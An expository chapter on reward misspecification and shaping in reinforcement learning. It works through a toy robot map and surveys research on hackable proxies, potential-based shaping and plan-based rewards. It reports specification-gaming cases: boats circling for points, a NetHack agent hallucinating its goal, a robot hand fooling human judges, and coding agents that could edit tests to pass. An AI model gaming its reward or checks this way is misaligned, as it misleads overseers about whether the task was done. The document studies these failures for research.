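A reward function is misspecified when it ranks behaviours differently from the designer's objective. Designers often accept some risk of this knowingly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) explains that designers replace the true reward with a proxy that is easier to measure or optimise. On the robot's map, the rewards at A and B are there to make optimisation easier. The designer can tell when the robot is at G, but hopes that the extra rewards will help the solver get it there.

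### Four ways to get a reward wrong

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for four simulated tasks and trained agents on them. They sorted the proxies into three types:

- Misweighting. The proxy contains the right things in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for acceleration.
- Ontological error. The proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
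- Error of scope. The proxy measures something in too few places, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

Five of the nine proxies led to poor results under the true reward: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four with ontological errors, and the only one with an error of scope. In one traffic simulation, agents controlled some of the cars joining a highway and got a reward for average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp instead. This let the many cars already on the highway keep moving fast, which raised the average speed but left the people in the stopped cars stuck.

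Plan rewards are not on this list, although they resemble some of the errors on it. The table compares them with three common errors, using the robot's map:

| Error | Example on the robot's map |
|---|---|
| Missing attribute | The floor at C is wet and the designer wants the robot to keep off it, but the reward ignores the floor |
| Wrong weight | The designer wants a quick arrival and a well-charged battery, but gives the battery too little weight |
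| Flawed measurement | A sensor reports that the robot is at G when it is only at B |
| Plan reward | The designer pays for A and B, which matter only as stops on the way to G |

A designer who writes a plan reward has added something that doesn't matter, so checking the objective for missing attributes will not reveal the plan reward. It could also be described as a wrong weight, since the correct weight for A and B is zero. This explains why raising R from 15 to 30 makes the robot take the shorter route. The rewards at A and B are still there, but they are now too small relative to R to affect the choice.

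### Collecting the steps or obeying the plan

A plan reward can fail in two ways. With R = 5, the robot circles between A and B and never reaches G. This is specification gaming, because the robot earns a high return without doing what the designer wanted. With R = 15, the robot follows the plan S, A, B, G. The reward is misspecified, because it gives the plan a higher return than a route that the designer would have preferred. But the robot is not gaming the specification, since the designer meant to reward this behaviour.

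To tell these failures apart, one can ask whether the designer had the behaviour in mind when writing the reward. Sometimes the agent does something unplanned and still reaches the goal. In the maze that Zhai and colleagues used, agents with a small goal reward took 24 steps instead of 12, on a route with more keys and doors. Nobody had planned that route, so this is gaming too, but the agents still completed the task.

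A better solver also affects the failures differently. The traffic agents behaved well until their networks were large enough to find the trick, and Pan and colleagues saw sudden changes of this kind with four of their nine proxies. Gaming can therefore appear after a designer has tested a weaker agent and found nothing wrong. Obedience to a poor plan is more stable, because with R = 15 the plan has the highest return and a better solver only makes the robot more likely to follow it.

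### Agents that collected the steps

In the best-known cases of gaming, agents found a way to earn a step reward repeatedly. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent got a reward for moving closer to the goal and learned to ride in circles, earning reward indefinitely without reaching the goal.

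The robot would do something similar if it got a reward of 1 for every move that brought it closer to G and 0 for any other move. Going straight to G through C has a return of 1.9, while going back and forth between S and C has a return of about 5.26. The fault is that moving away from G isn't penalized. If each move away from G had a reward of −1, going back and forth would have a return of only about 0.53, and the robot would go to G.

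Researchers often tell a similar story about simulated soccer players. The players got a reward for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer, and learned to stay beside it and touch it as often as they could.

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. They used the game's score as the reward and assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

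Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell this case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI research. They point out that one cannot find the fault by reading the reward function alone. Rewarding an agent for items along a path is a reasonable way to get it to follow the path, provided that the items do not reappear. In CoastRunners the items reappeared, and the lagoon gave the boat room to wait for them.

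The collection has later examples from more complicated games:

- StarCraft II (2019). Agents controlling an army got a reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One type of enemy could regrow its shields, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again, instead of finishing the enemy off.
- NetHack (2021). The aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Agents almost never manage this, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which goes up when they kill monsters, collect gold or go deeper. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters there.
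- Minecraft (2022). An agent got rewards for obtaining items that it needed for making better tools. It found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without the agent having crafted it. The reward function counted the item, but the agent could not use it, so it never got as far as making a pickaxe.

The Minecraft case combines a step reward with a flawed measurement. The researchers also trained an agent that had previously learned from recordings of the first few minutes of human games, and it did not get stuck exploiting the glitch. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that already knows how to craft real items can reach the larger rewards that depend on them, so it would lose more reward than it gained by exploiting the glitch. Similarly, circling on the robot's map stops being worthwhile compared with following the plan once the reward at G is large enough.

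### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when a proxy could lead an agent astray. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

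In other words, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable, and improving a policy under one cannot make it worse under the other.

For the robot with R = 15, the written reward gives 1 at A, 1 at B and 15 at G. Let the true reward be 15 at G and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.9 for both:

| Behaviour | Return under the written reward | Return under the true reward |
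|---|---|---|
| S, A, B, G | 14.05 | 12.15 |
| S, C, G | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Circling between A and B | 10 | 0 |

The written reward ranks the plan above the shorter route, and the true reward does the opposite, so the two functions are hackable. The written reward misranks the designer's own plan, so a reward can be hackable even when the agent does just what the designer had in mind.

With R = 30, the written reward ranks the shorter route first, and no two of the 16 policies that always make the same choice in the same state are ranked in opposite orders by the two rewards. This changes if the robot may choose at random. Suppose it goes back and forth between S and C, and at C enters G one time in a hundred. Its return is about 1.36 under both rewards. Circling between A and B has a written return of 10 and a true return of 0, so it ranks above the random policy under the written reward and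 below it under the true reward. The functions are therefore hackable again, although a solver that runs to completion would send the robot straight to G through C.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, if all policies are allowed, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result also holds for only the policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Adding a step reward therefore makes the original and new reward functions hackable if it changes the ranking of policies, except when one of them gives every policy the same return.

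If only a finite set of policies is considered, an imperfect proxy can be unhackable. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

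Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict. Hacking is impossible with an unhackable proxy, but it isn't certain with a hackable one. The definition also doesn't depend on how much the designer loses, and they suggest counting only disagreements where the true returns differ by more than some amount. With R = 15, the plan's true return is 1.35 (10%) lower, which some designers would accept.

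*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for the true reward, since people would not call every suboptimal result reward hacking. Its definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, sets the threshold with a reference policy. A proxy is hackable if the best policy under the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward to begin with, which excludes nonsensical proxies. The robot's two reward functions correlate on the plan's three moves, because both give the largest reward for entering G.

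If the reference policy is the designer's plan, this definition separates the robot's two failures:

| R | What the solver returns | Skalse and colleagues, 16 deterministic policies | Skalse and colleagues, all policies | Threshold set by the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Circling | Hackable | Hackable | Hackable |
| 15 | The plan | Hackable | Hackable | Not hackable |
| 30 | The shorter route | Not hackable | Hackable | Not hackable |

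The last column matches the ordinary meaning of gaming best, but it depends on the reference policy. Someone who knew the route through C would use that as the reference, and the reward with R = 15 would then also count as hackable.

### Treating means as ends

Marklund and colleagues considered and rejected the argument that rewarding useful intermediate states should do little harm because it encourages the agent to do the task the way a person would. In their three-state example, described earlier, the agent leaves the common state with a small probability ε per step and has to pass through the instrumental goal (reward −1) to reach the terminal goal (reward M). Their theorem covers written rewards that mix the true reward with the value of each state, but the reason for the failure is easier to see with a simpler mistake.

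Suppose the designer writes the correct reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where the written reward is M/20 instead of −1. Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01, so the agent gets 5 for each step at the instrumental goal and 100 at the terminal goal. If the agent always moves on, one full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 105, or about 1.03 per step. If the agent stays at the instrumental goal, it earns 5 per step. The solver therefore keeps it there, where the true reward is −1 on every step, the lowest true average any policy can have.

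The reward at the instrumental goal could be much smaller and still have this effect. With these numbers, it only has to exceed about 0.99, which is less than 1% of the reward at the terminal goal.

This happens only because the agent rarely manages to reach the terminal goal but can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely. If ε were 0.5 instead of 0.01, always moving on would earn about 26 per step, so the agent would do that. If the agent could not stay at the instrumental goal, it would collect the reward of 5 once per round and continue to the terminal goal. Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure in other environments that meet these two conditions.

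The proof of the theorem shows that if value makes up at least a share β of the written reward, the worst average follows whenever ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For a share of 3%, an ε below 0.01 and an M above 10,000 are enough. These bounds are stricter than necessary, since a share of just over 2% was enough in the earlier example with M = 100 and ε = 0.01.

### Learning a plan reward from people's choices

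A reward function can end up containing a plan even if nobody writes one into it. In a common method, people look at pairs of short clips of behaviour and choose the better one, and an algorithm finds a reward function that explains their choices. The algorithm assumes that

probability of choosing clip 1 = σ(return of clip 1 − return of clip 2),

where σ is the logistic function, which gives 0.5 for a difference of zero and approaches 1 as the difference grows.

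But people also consider what a clip is likely to lead to. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of a robot that should reach one corner of a grid. If neither clip shows it arriving, both have a return of zero, and the algorithm assumes that people have no preference. In practice, people would choose the clip in which the robot gets closer.

On the robot's map, a person might compare a clip of the robot going from S to A to B with one of it going from S to A and back to S. Most people who wanted the robot at G would choose the clip that ends at B. To fit this choice, the algorithm has to assign B a higher reward than S. Enough such choices produce a reward for progress along a route, although the people were thinking only about G.

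Marklund and colleagues model these choices by adding the value of a clip's last state to its return. They prove that the standard algorithm can learn value entirely in place of reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between single moves from the same state, and enough different comparisons to connect all the states. Both clips then start with the same reward, which cancels out, so only the difference in value between their final states can explain the choice. The algorithm records this difference as a difference in reward.

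In the three-state example, a reward learned this way leads to the worst possible average whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε = 0.01. The terminal goal is worth visiting only if M is above 1, so the learned reward fails in almost every case where the goal is worth visiting. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone.

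Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar in 2018, when they trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. Marklund and colleagues attribute the first behavior to value being mistaken for reward and call the second a similar phenomenon. The agent in Private Eye also sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed, which suggests that it was rewarded for almost catching him, but Marklund and colleagues treat that as a separate fault.

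The other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist might treat compulsive hand-washing by having patients delay washing for a minute, then for longer and longer. If its reward comes from comparing transcripts of real sessions, it may earn a separate reward for getting a patient to wait briefly. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist would earn more by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. A company would notice and correct this fault, but another intermediate step might then cause the same problem.

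Marklund and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their theorem about slight mixing. It covers only the three-state example, and it uses a definition that they think is too restrictive for practice. A learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, even if expectations about the future strongly influence it. They leave a looser definition, and a theorem for more complex environments, to future work.

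A possible remedy is to have the algorithm learn a reward and a value separately from the same choices, as Van Roy describes. It could then attribute the preference for B to what comes after B. But the separation would have to be very good, since even a small amount of value in the reward can cause the failure.

### False beliefs about the environment

The value that people give to B depends on what they believe about the map. *Expectation Alignment* builds its account of misspecification on such beliefs. A designer has expectations about which states the robot will visit and how often, for example that it reaches G at least sometimes and never enters a certain room. The designer also has a picture of the environment, which may be wrong. The account uses three definitions:

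- A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy that the designer thinks the robot might choose would meet the expectations in the environment as the designer imagines it.
- A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if some optimal policy in the real environment fails to meet an expectation.
- A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets all the expectations in the real environment.

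The robot's reward with R = 10.5 can be both human-sufficient and misspecified. As shown earlier, the robot follows the plan to G while the door between B and G is open, but circles once someone locks it. A designer who expects the robot to reach G and doesn't know about the lock will therefore think the reward is good enough.

In the paper's example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has mistaken each for the other. Any reward that makes the agent press the switch the designer believes is safe will take it to the unsafe state, and any reward that makes it press the other switch will look wrong to the designer. The paper concludes that there may be no reward function that works in both the environment the designer imagines and the real one. It presents this as a problem for methods such as inverse reward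 design, which look for a single true reward.

The example is less general than it seems, because it depends on the designer having to reward pressing a switch. The paper defines rewards by state and action, and the agent cannot act once it is in an end state, so the designer cannot reward being in the safe state. If the designer could reward arriving there, as the function r(s, a, s′) on the robot's map allows, the same reward would work whichever switch the agent pressed to get there, and the confusion about the switches would do no damage. Rewarding the outcome instead of the means would not always solve the problem, though. In Littman and colleagues' example of the rough and slippery ways to a goal, the right penalty depended on the chance of slipping, so a designer who misjudged that chance could still choose the wrong penalty.

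The definition of misspecification also doesn't cover a robot that follows a poor plan. With R = 15 and all doors open, the robot reaches G as expected, so the reward counts as correctly specified. Adding expectations about A and B wouldn't help, because the robot meets those too. An expectation that the robot will visit A is also as ambiguous as a reward for doing so, since the designer may want the visit or only believe it is necessary.

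Asking the designer could resolve this. *Expectation Alignment* proposes an algorithm that uses the written reward to infer what the designer might expect, then asks the designer questions. If the robot asked whether it had to go through A, a designer who cared only about G would say no, even without knowing about the route through C.

### Gaming a reward for the outcome

The step rewards in CoastRunners and StarCraft went wrong because the agents could collect them repeatedly. A single reward for finishing removes this opportunity, but agents can exploit such rewards in other ways. The StarCraft researchers also trained agents without the reward for damage. These agents learned to leave the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently for them. The rewards went up, and the researchers at first thought that the agents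 were learning to fight.

In this case the agents got the win that the reward described, but the researchers had wanted them to achieve it themselves, which the reward did not require. The researchers closed the loophole by changing the environment so that the built-in player could no longer step in.

In other cases, the agent obtains the reward without achieving the outcome. Dharna and colleagues describe a NetHack task in which the agent has to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon. In 2024, an agent that also had a learned reward for signs of progress, which came from a language model, was recorded as succeeding in 40% of its attempts, far more than earlier agents. The researchers found that it stayed on the first level, killed a creature called a yellow mold and ate it. This made it hallucinate, so that the monsters kept changing their appearance. Eventually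 one looked like the Oracle, and the reward function registered a success.

Human judges can make the same mistake. In a 2017 experiment, people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged how well it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

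The same problem occurs in programming. Dharna and colleagues note that language models can write code that passes its tests but still contains security flaws. A coding agent rewarded when all the tests pass could also edit the tests, if it has permission, and earn the reward without writing a working program. This reward contains no plan or checkpoints, so leaving out step rewards would not prevent the problem. The designer would have to protect the tests or check the program in some other way.

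## Giving a plan as advice while keeping the goal separate

The best argument for plan rewards is that a learner with a goal-only reward may never reach the goal. The robot's map is small enough that random moves lead to G after six moves on average. But if a task requires 20 particular actions in a row, with four to choose from each time, a learner that acts at random gets all 20 right about once in 4²⁰ attempts, or roughly a trillion. Until then every reward is zero, so it has nothing to learn from.

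Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, used a task of this kind based on Minecraft. The agent has to make a series of tools before it can harvest grass, and walking into lava ends the episode. A standard Q-learning agent rewarded only for harvesting the grass never succeeded in a test during 500,000 training steps.

Checkpoint rewards would help such a learner, but they change the problem it solves. The PDDL manual avoided this by marking hints, so that deleting a hint left the problem unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of added reward that can also be deleted without changing the problem.

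### Added rewards that cancel out

The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. On each move from s to s′, the robot gets the original reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added term is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one. To advise the robot to follow S, A, B, G, the designer can use potentials of 0 for S, 1 for A and 2 for B, with 0 for C and G. With γ = 0.9, the plan's three moves have these added terms:

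| Move | Added term | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A to B | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| B to G | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.81 × (−2) = −1.62 |

The contributions add up to zero, and both moves of the shorter route have added terms of zero. If the original reward is R for reaching G, the plan therefore returns 0.81R and the shorter route 0.9R, so the shorter route is best for every positive R. With rewards of 1 for A and B, it was best only if R was above about 21.1. Circling between A and B also no longer increases the return, because each move back from B to A has an added term of 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1.

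The same cancellation happens in any MDP. If the robot visits s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted sum of the added terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with the same power of γ but opposite signs, so they cancel and only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term is zero if the episode ends at sₙ, because the designer has set Φ(sₙ) to zero, and it shrinks towards zero with γⁿ if the episode never ends. The added terms therefore change the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the robot starts but not on what it does. When outcomes are random, this is true of each possible outcome and so of the average. Every policy's expected return from a given state changes by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The optimal policies therefore stay optimal, and the shaped and original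 rewards are unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

The proof only holds if the discount factor in F is the same as the one in the return, the potentials are bounded, and the potential is zero wherever an episode ends. Müller and colleagues point out that the last condition also applies when the designer cuts off a training run after a fixed number of steps.

For example, suppose R is 1, each run stops after four moves, and the designer leaves the potential of B at 2 when the run stops. A robot that goes S, A, B, A, B gets 0.9⁴ × 2 ≈ 1.31 from the added terms, while the shorter route returns 0.9. Setting the potential to zero when the run stops, wherever the robot is, removes this advantage.

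*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that no other kind of added reward is safe unless the designer knows more about the MDP. For example, the rewards of 1 at A and B were harmless with R = 30, but the designer needed the map to know that. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that are not differences in potential, including the one that led the simulated bicycle to ride in circles. Without discounting, rewards that are differences in potential sum to zero around any loop.

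### Putting the advice in the initial estimates

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that the same advice can be given without changing the reward at all. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

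where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

Now compare two learners. The first starts with estimates of zero and gets the shaped reward r + F. The second gets only r, but each of its estimates starts at Φ(s) instead of zero. If Q stands for the first learner's estimates, the bracket for the second learner is

r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

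Rearranging this gives r + F + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is the bracketed term in the first learner's update. Both learners therefore make the same adjustment after the same experience, and their estimates for a state always differ by Φ(s).

If α = 0.5, the robot's first move from A to B raises the first learner's estimate for that move from 0 to 0.4 and the second learner's from 1 to 1.4. Each learner's estimate for moving to B is now 0.4 higher than its estimate for going back to S.

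*Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) explains that the equivalence holds only if the learner chooses actions by the differences between estimates, not by their absolute size. The common ε-greedy rule meets this condition. It takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action otherwise.

A designer can therefore leave the reward as R for reaching G and put the plan in the learner's starting estimates. A colleague who reads the reward function then sees only the goal. The plan's influence is also temporary, because experience gradually replaces the estimates.

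A solver with a map can also use the potentials as starting values. With R = 5, value iteration follows the plan after one sweep and takes the shorter route from the second sweep on. With the same R, the earlier rewards for A and B made it circle from the third sweep on.

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that the equivalence holds only under unrealistically strict conditions, since the two learners must have the same sequence of experiences. This is less restrictive than it sounds for learners that store estimates in a table, because if both start in the same place and use the same random numbers, they choose the same actions and have the same experiences.

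The equivalence is harder to use with neural networks. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a designer can't easily set a network's initial estimates, and that its estimates for unvisited states may change during training. Adding the potentials to the reward may then be more practical.

### From a symbolic plan to potentials

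Grzes and Kudenko (2008), in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, automated the choice of potentials. The designer describes the task in STRIPS, a notation for planning problems that lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. A planner then finds a sequence of abstract states, such as "the robot is in room C and has flag C". Each detailed state, such as a particular square in that room, gets a potential equal to its abstract state's position in the plan.

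The method also needs potentials for states outside the plan. If these were all zero, the agent would be penalised for leaving the plan and could get stuck if the plan's next step turned out to be impossible. Grzes and Kudenko instead give such a state the potential of the last plan state the agent visited. If the agent has reached the state from several points in the plan, they use the highest of those potentials. The agent then gets no bonus for leaving the plan and very little penalty.

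The method was tested in a maze of rooms containing six flags. At the exit, the agent gets a reward proportional to the number of flags it has collected, and the episode ends even if flags remain. One flag is close to a short route to the exit, so the agent can easily settle for collecting only that one.

They used two learning algorithms. SARSA is similar to Q-learning but updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. DynaQ also learns a model of the maze and practises on it between real moves. Each ran ten times:

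| Algorithm | Without shaping | With potentials from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA | Never more than one flag | All six flags in some runs |
| DynaQ | 5.4 flags on average | All six flags in every run |

More complete advice did not always help. Grzes and Kudenko also solved the abstract version of the maze for every state, not just those on the plan, and used the resulting values as potentials. With SARSA, these potentials worked worse than the number of flags collected so far.

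In one SARSA run, the agent visited 202 abstract states under the complete advice and 106 under the single plan. With the complete advice, the agent may have had so many promising routes that it learned none of them well before the short route with one flag looked best. Agents in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* also learned more slowly when the reward allowed more plans. With potentials, however, choosing a single plan doesn't make the other routes worse under the reward.

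### What a wrong plan costs

The theorem says which policies are optimal, but not how soon a learner will find one. Grzes and Kudenko tested this by giving the planner false or incomplete information:

- A door that the planner didn't know about. The agents found the shortcut, because going through it raised the potential from 6 to 9 at once.
- A door that didn't exist. SARSA did very badly, but DynaQ came close to the best solution.
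- A flag missing from the plan. Only DynaQ with potentials from the plan did better than the plan itself.
- Flags in an inefficient order. Only DynaQ did better than the plan, and only when the potential also included the number of flags collected.

In the last two cases, most of the learners never improved on a mediocre plan, even though a better policy would have earned more reward. They behaved just like learners rewarded for following the plan, but here more training or a better learning algorithm can fix the problem.

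In *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) studied plans that included collecting flags that didn't exist. In their illustration, every later step of the plan requires the agent to have collected the missing flag, so the agent never reaches those steps and gets no further guidance. Agents with such plans performed below their potential throughout 50,000 episodes.

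Their remedy is to let the agent correct the plan:

1. The agent keeps a confidence score for each flag, equal to the number of episodes in which it found the flag divided by the number in which it didn't.
2. If the score falls below 0.3, the agent searches the room where the flag should be, trying every move from every square.
3. If the flag isn't there, the agent deletes it from the planner's information, and the planner produces a new plan.

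After a few hundred episodes, agents using this procedure did as well as agents that had the correct plan from the start. They stopped following the wrong advice without any change to the reward for delivering flags. The theorem still holds when the potentials change during training, provided that the agent loses the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on entering it.

The procedure handles flags that don't exist, but not missing steps or steps in the wrong order. It wouldn't help the robot's designer, whose plan has no false steps but overlooks C. The search also requires a simulator that can return the agent to an earlier position.

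### When potentials fail to guide

Potentials can also fail to help when the plan is good. Müller and colleagues found that potentials that rise by the same amount at each step work poorly for long plans. With potentials of 0, 1, 2 and so on, moving from step k to step k + 1 has an added term of

γ(k + 1) − k.

With γ = 0.9, this is positive for the first nine moves of a plan, zero for the tenth and negative from then on, so the agent is penalized for making progress after the tenth move. The penalties cancel out over a whole episode, as the theorem requires, but a learner that hasn't yet reached the goal gets only the penalties.

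A higher discount factor postpones this problem, but the agent also loses reward on every move that leaves its potential unchanged. With γ = 0.99, an agent that has just gone from step 1 to step 2 can make about 68 more such moves before these losses outweigh its bonus, while one that has just gone from step 10 to step 11 can make only about 8.

Müller and colleagues solve this by multiplying the potential by a constant b at each step instead of adding to it. With b = 32, which they used in their experiments, the agent has about 344 moves at every stage.

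They compared the two kinds of potential on a household task in which a robot has to collect keys and open doors. When they added ten useless steps to the plan, agents with evenly rising potentials never passed a test. Multiplying potentials gave the highest success rate of any method. On the Minecraft task, the plan began with collecting four pieces of wood, although the agent could carry only one. With multiplying potentials, the agents solved the task reliably in all ten runs after 150,000 steps.

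Müller and Kudenko identify another cause of failure, which is a mismatch between the rewards and the learner's initial estimates. If every estimate starts at Q₀, the first update raises the estimate for a move only if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀.

Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of −1 per move, keeps the potentials of 0, 1 and 2, and starts all estimates at zero. The plan's first move then has a total reward of −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, and its second has −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. Both estimates fall below those of moves the robot hasn't tried, so at first it avoids repeating the moves the potentials were meant to encourage.

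Even perfect advice can fail this way. For agents on a 25 × 25 grid, Müller and Kudenko set each state's potential to its true value. The best move from any state then has a reward of zero, and every other move has a negative reward. These rewards match the optimal advantages described earlier.

With initial estimates of 1, the agent had to try every move, often several times, before the estimates became useful. With initial estimates of −1, a poor move could look better than untried ones only because the agent had tried it. Neither version learned the task in 100,000 steps, while an agent that started at zero learned it quickly.

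They fix this by adding a constant to every potential except those of end states. In the example with a penalty of 1 per move, subtracting 10 from the potentials of S, A, B and C gives −10, −9, −8 and −10. The plan's first two moves then have rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 again.

But now any move that ends the episode has a large positive reward, even if the episode ends only because time has run out. If an episode is cut off as the robot leaves A, its last reward is −1 + 0 + 9 = 8. In Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments with a negative reward for each step, some agents kept returning to places where earlier episodes had been cut off. The theorem still applied, but these agents didn't find the goal during training.

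### Rewarding the plan and guaranteeing only the destination

Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, argue that potentials guide learning weakly because their rewards cancel out. If an agent moves to a useful position and then leaves it, the penalty for leaving cancels the reward for arriving, so the agent may get no signal that moving there was a good idea. They therefore reward the agent directly for being near the plan and accept a weaker guarantee.

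The plan is a list of L states, numbered from 0. The agent gets 1 for every step that takes it to a state in the goal region. In their main experiment, its reward everywhere else is

½ × (k + 1)/L × exp(−d²/2σ²),

where k is the number of the nearest plan state, d is the distance to it, and σ controls how quickly the reward falls off. The reward rises as the agent gets closer to the plan or further along it. Unlike the DeepMimic reward, it doesn't depend on a timetable, so a late agent loses nothing by being late except through discounting.

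This reward can change which policy is optimal, but Schubert and colleagues guarantee that an optimal agent still ends up in the same region as it would under the original reward. They call the method final-volume-preserving reward shaping.

The guarantee requires a high enough discount factor. Suppose the agent can reach the goal region in t steps and stay there, and that no reward outside the region is above c, which is less than 1. An agent that stays outside forever gets at most c/(1 − γ). An agent that goes straight to the region gets at least γᵗ⁻¹/(1 − γ). Going there is therefore better if

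γ > c^(1/(t − 1)).

For c = 0.5 and a goal 100 steps away, γ must be above about 0.993.

The robot's map shows what the guarantee leaves out. Suppose that the robot can now stay at G, earning 1 on every step there, and gets 0.5 for entering A and 0.7 for entering B. The condition is met, because G is two moves from S and 0.9 is above 0.7. These are the returns with γ = 0.9:

| Behaviour | Return |
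|---|---|
| S, A, B, then stay at G | 0.5 + 0.63 + 8.1 = 9.23 |
| S, C, then stay at G | 9 |
| Circling between A and B | 5.95 |

The robot ends at G, as promised, but it takes the designer's longer route. If the rewards for A and B were halved, it would go through C. A designer who cares only that the robot gets to G can accept either route, but one who also wants it to get there quickly has to choose the sizes of those rewards carefully.

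Schubert and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that pushes a box across a table to a target. They drew up the plan by hand using a model without noise, but the robot moved at random on 10% of steps, so it couldn't simply carry out the plan.

They trained 40 agents with each kind of reward. An agent counted as consistently successful if the box ended within 0.1 units of the target on average over 30 tests, on a table 3 units wide. Some agents with the direct plan reward achieved this after about 300 training episodes, while none with potential-based shaping or no shaping had achieved it after 1,500. The direct reward also did better in other pushing and lifting tasks, although its advantage was slight on a simple pushing task with a different learning algorithm.

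The comparison may be unfair to potentials. Schubert and colleagues tried several shapes and sizes of potential, but the one they used in the main experiment rises evenly along the plan. With their discount factor of 0.9, an agent on the plan gets no added reward for moving from the ninth plan state to the tenth, and is penalized each time it advances one state after that. Müller and colleagues later corrected this fault with multiplying potentials, so the experiment doesn't show that well-chosen potentials would have failed.

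The worst-case guarantee probably doesn't cover the experiment either, because with γ = 0.9 and rewards of up to 0.5 outside the goal region, it applies only to tasks of at most seven steps. The robot could move no more than 0.1 in any direction per step. Schubert and colleagues prove a weaker condition for rewards that the agent can follow upwards in regular stages, but say it describes other rewards only qualitatively. They also warn that a plan wrong overall could mislead the agent.

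### A different reward for a limited agent

The approaches so far try to preserve the original optimal policy, or at least its destination. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) question whether a designer should want this when the agent can't find the optimal policy. They distinguish the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the agent's reward, which the agent tries to maximise. The optimal reward problem is to choose the agent's reward so that the resulting behaviour earns as much objective reward as possible.

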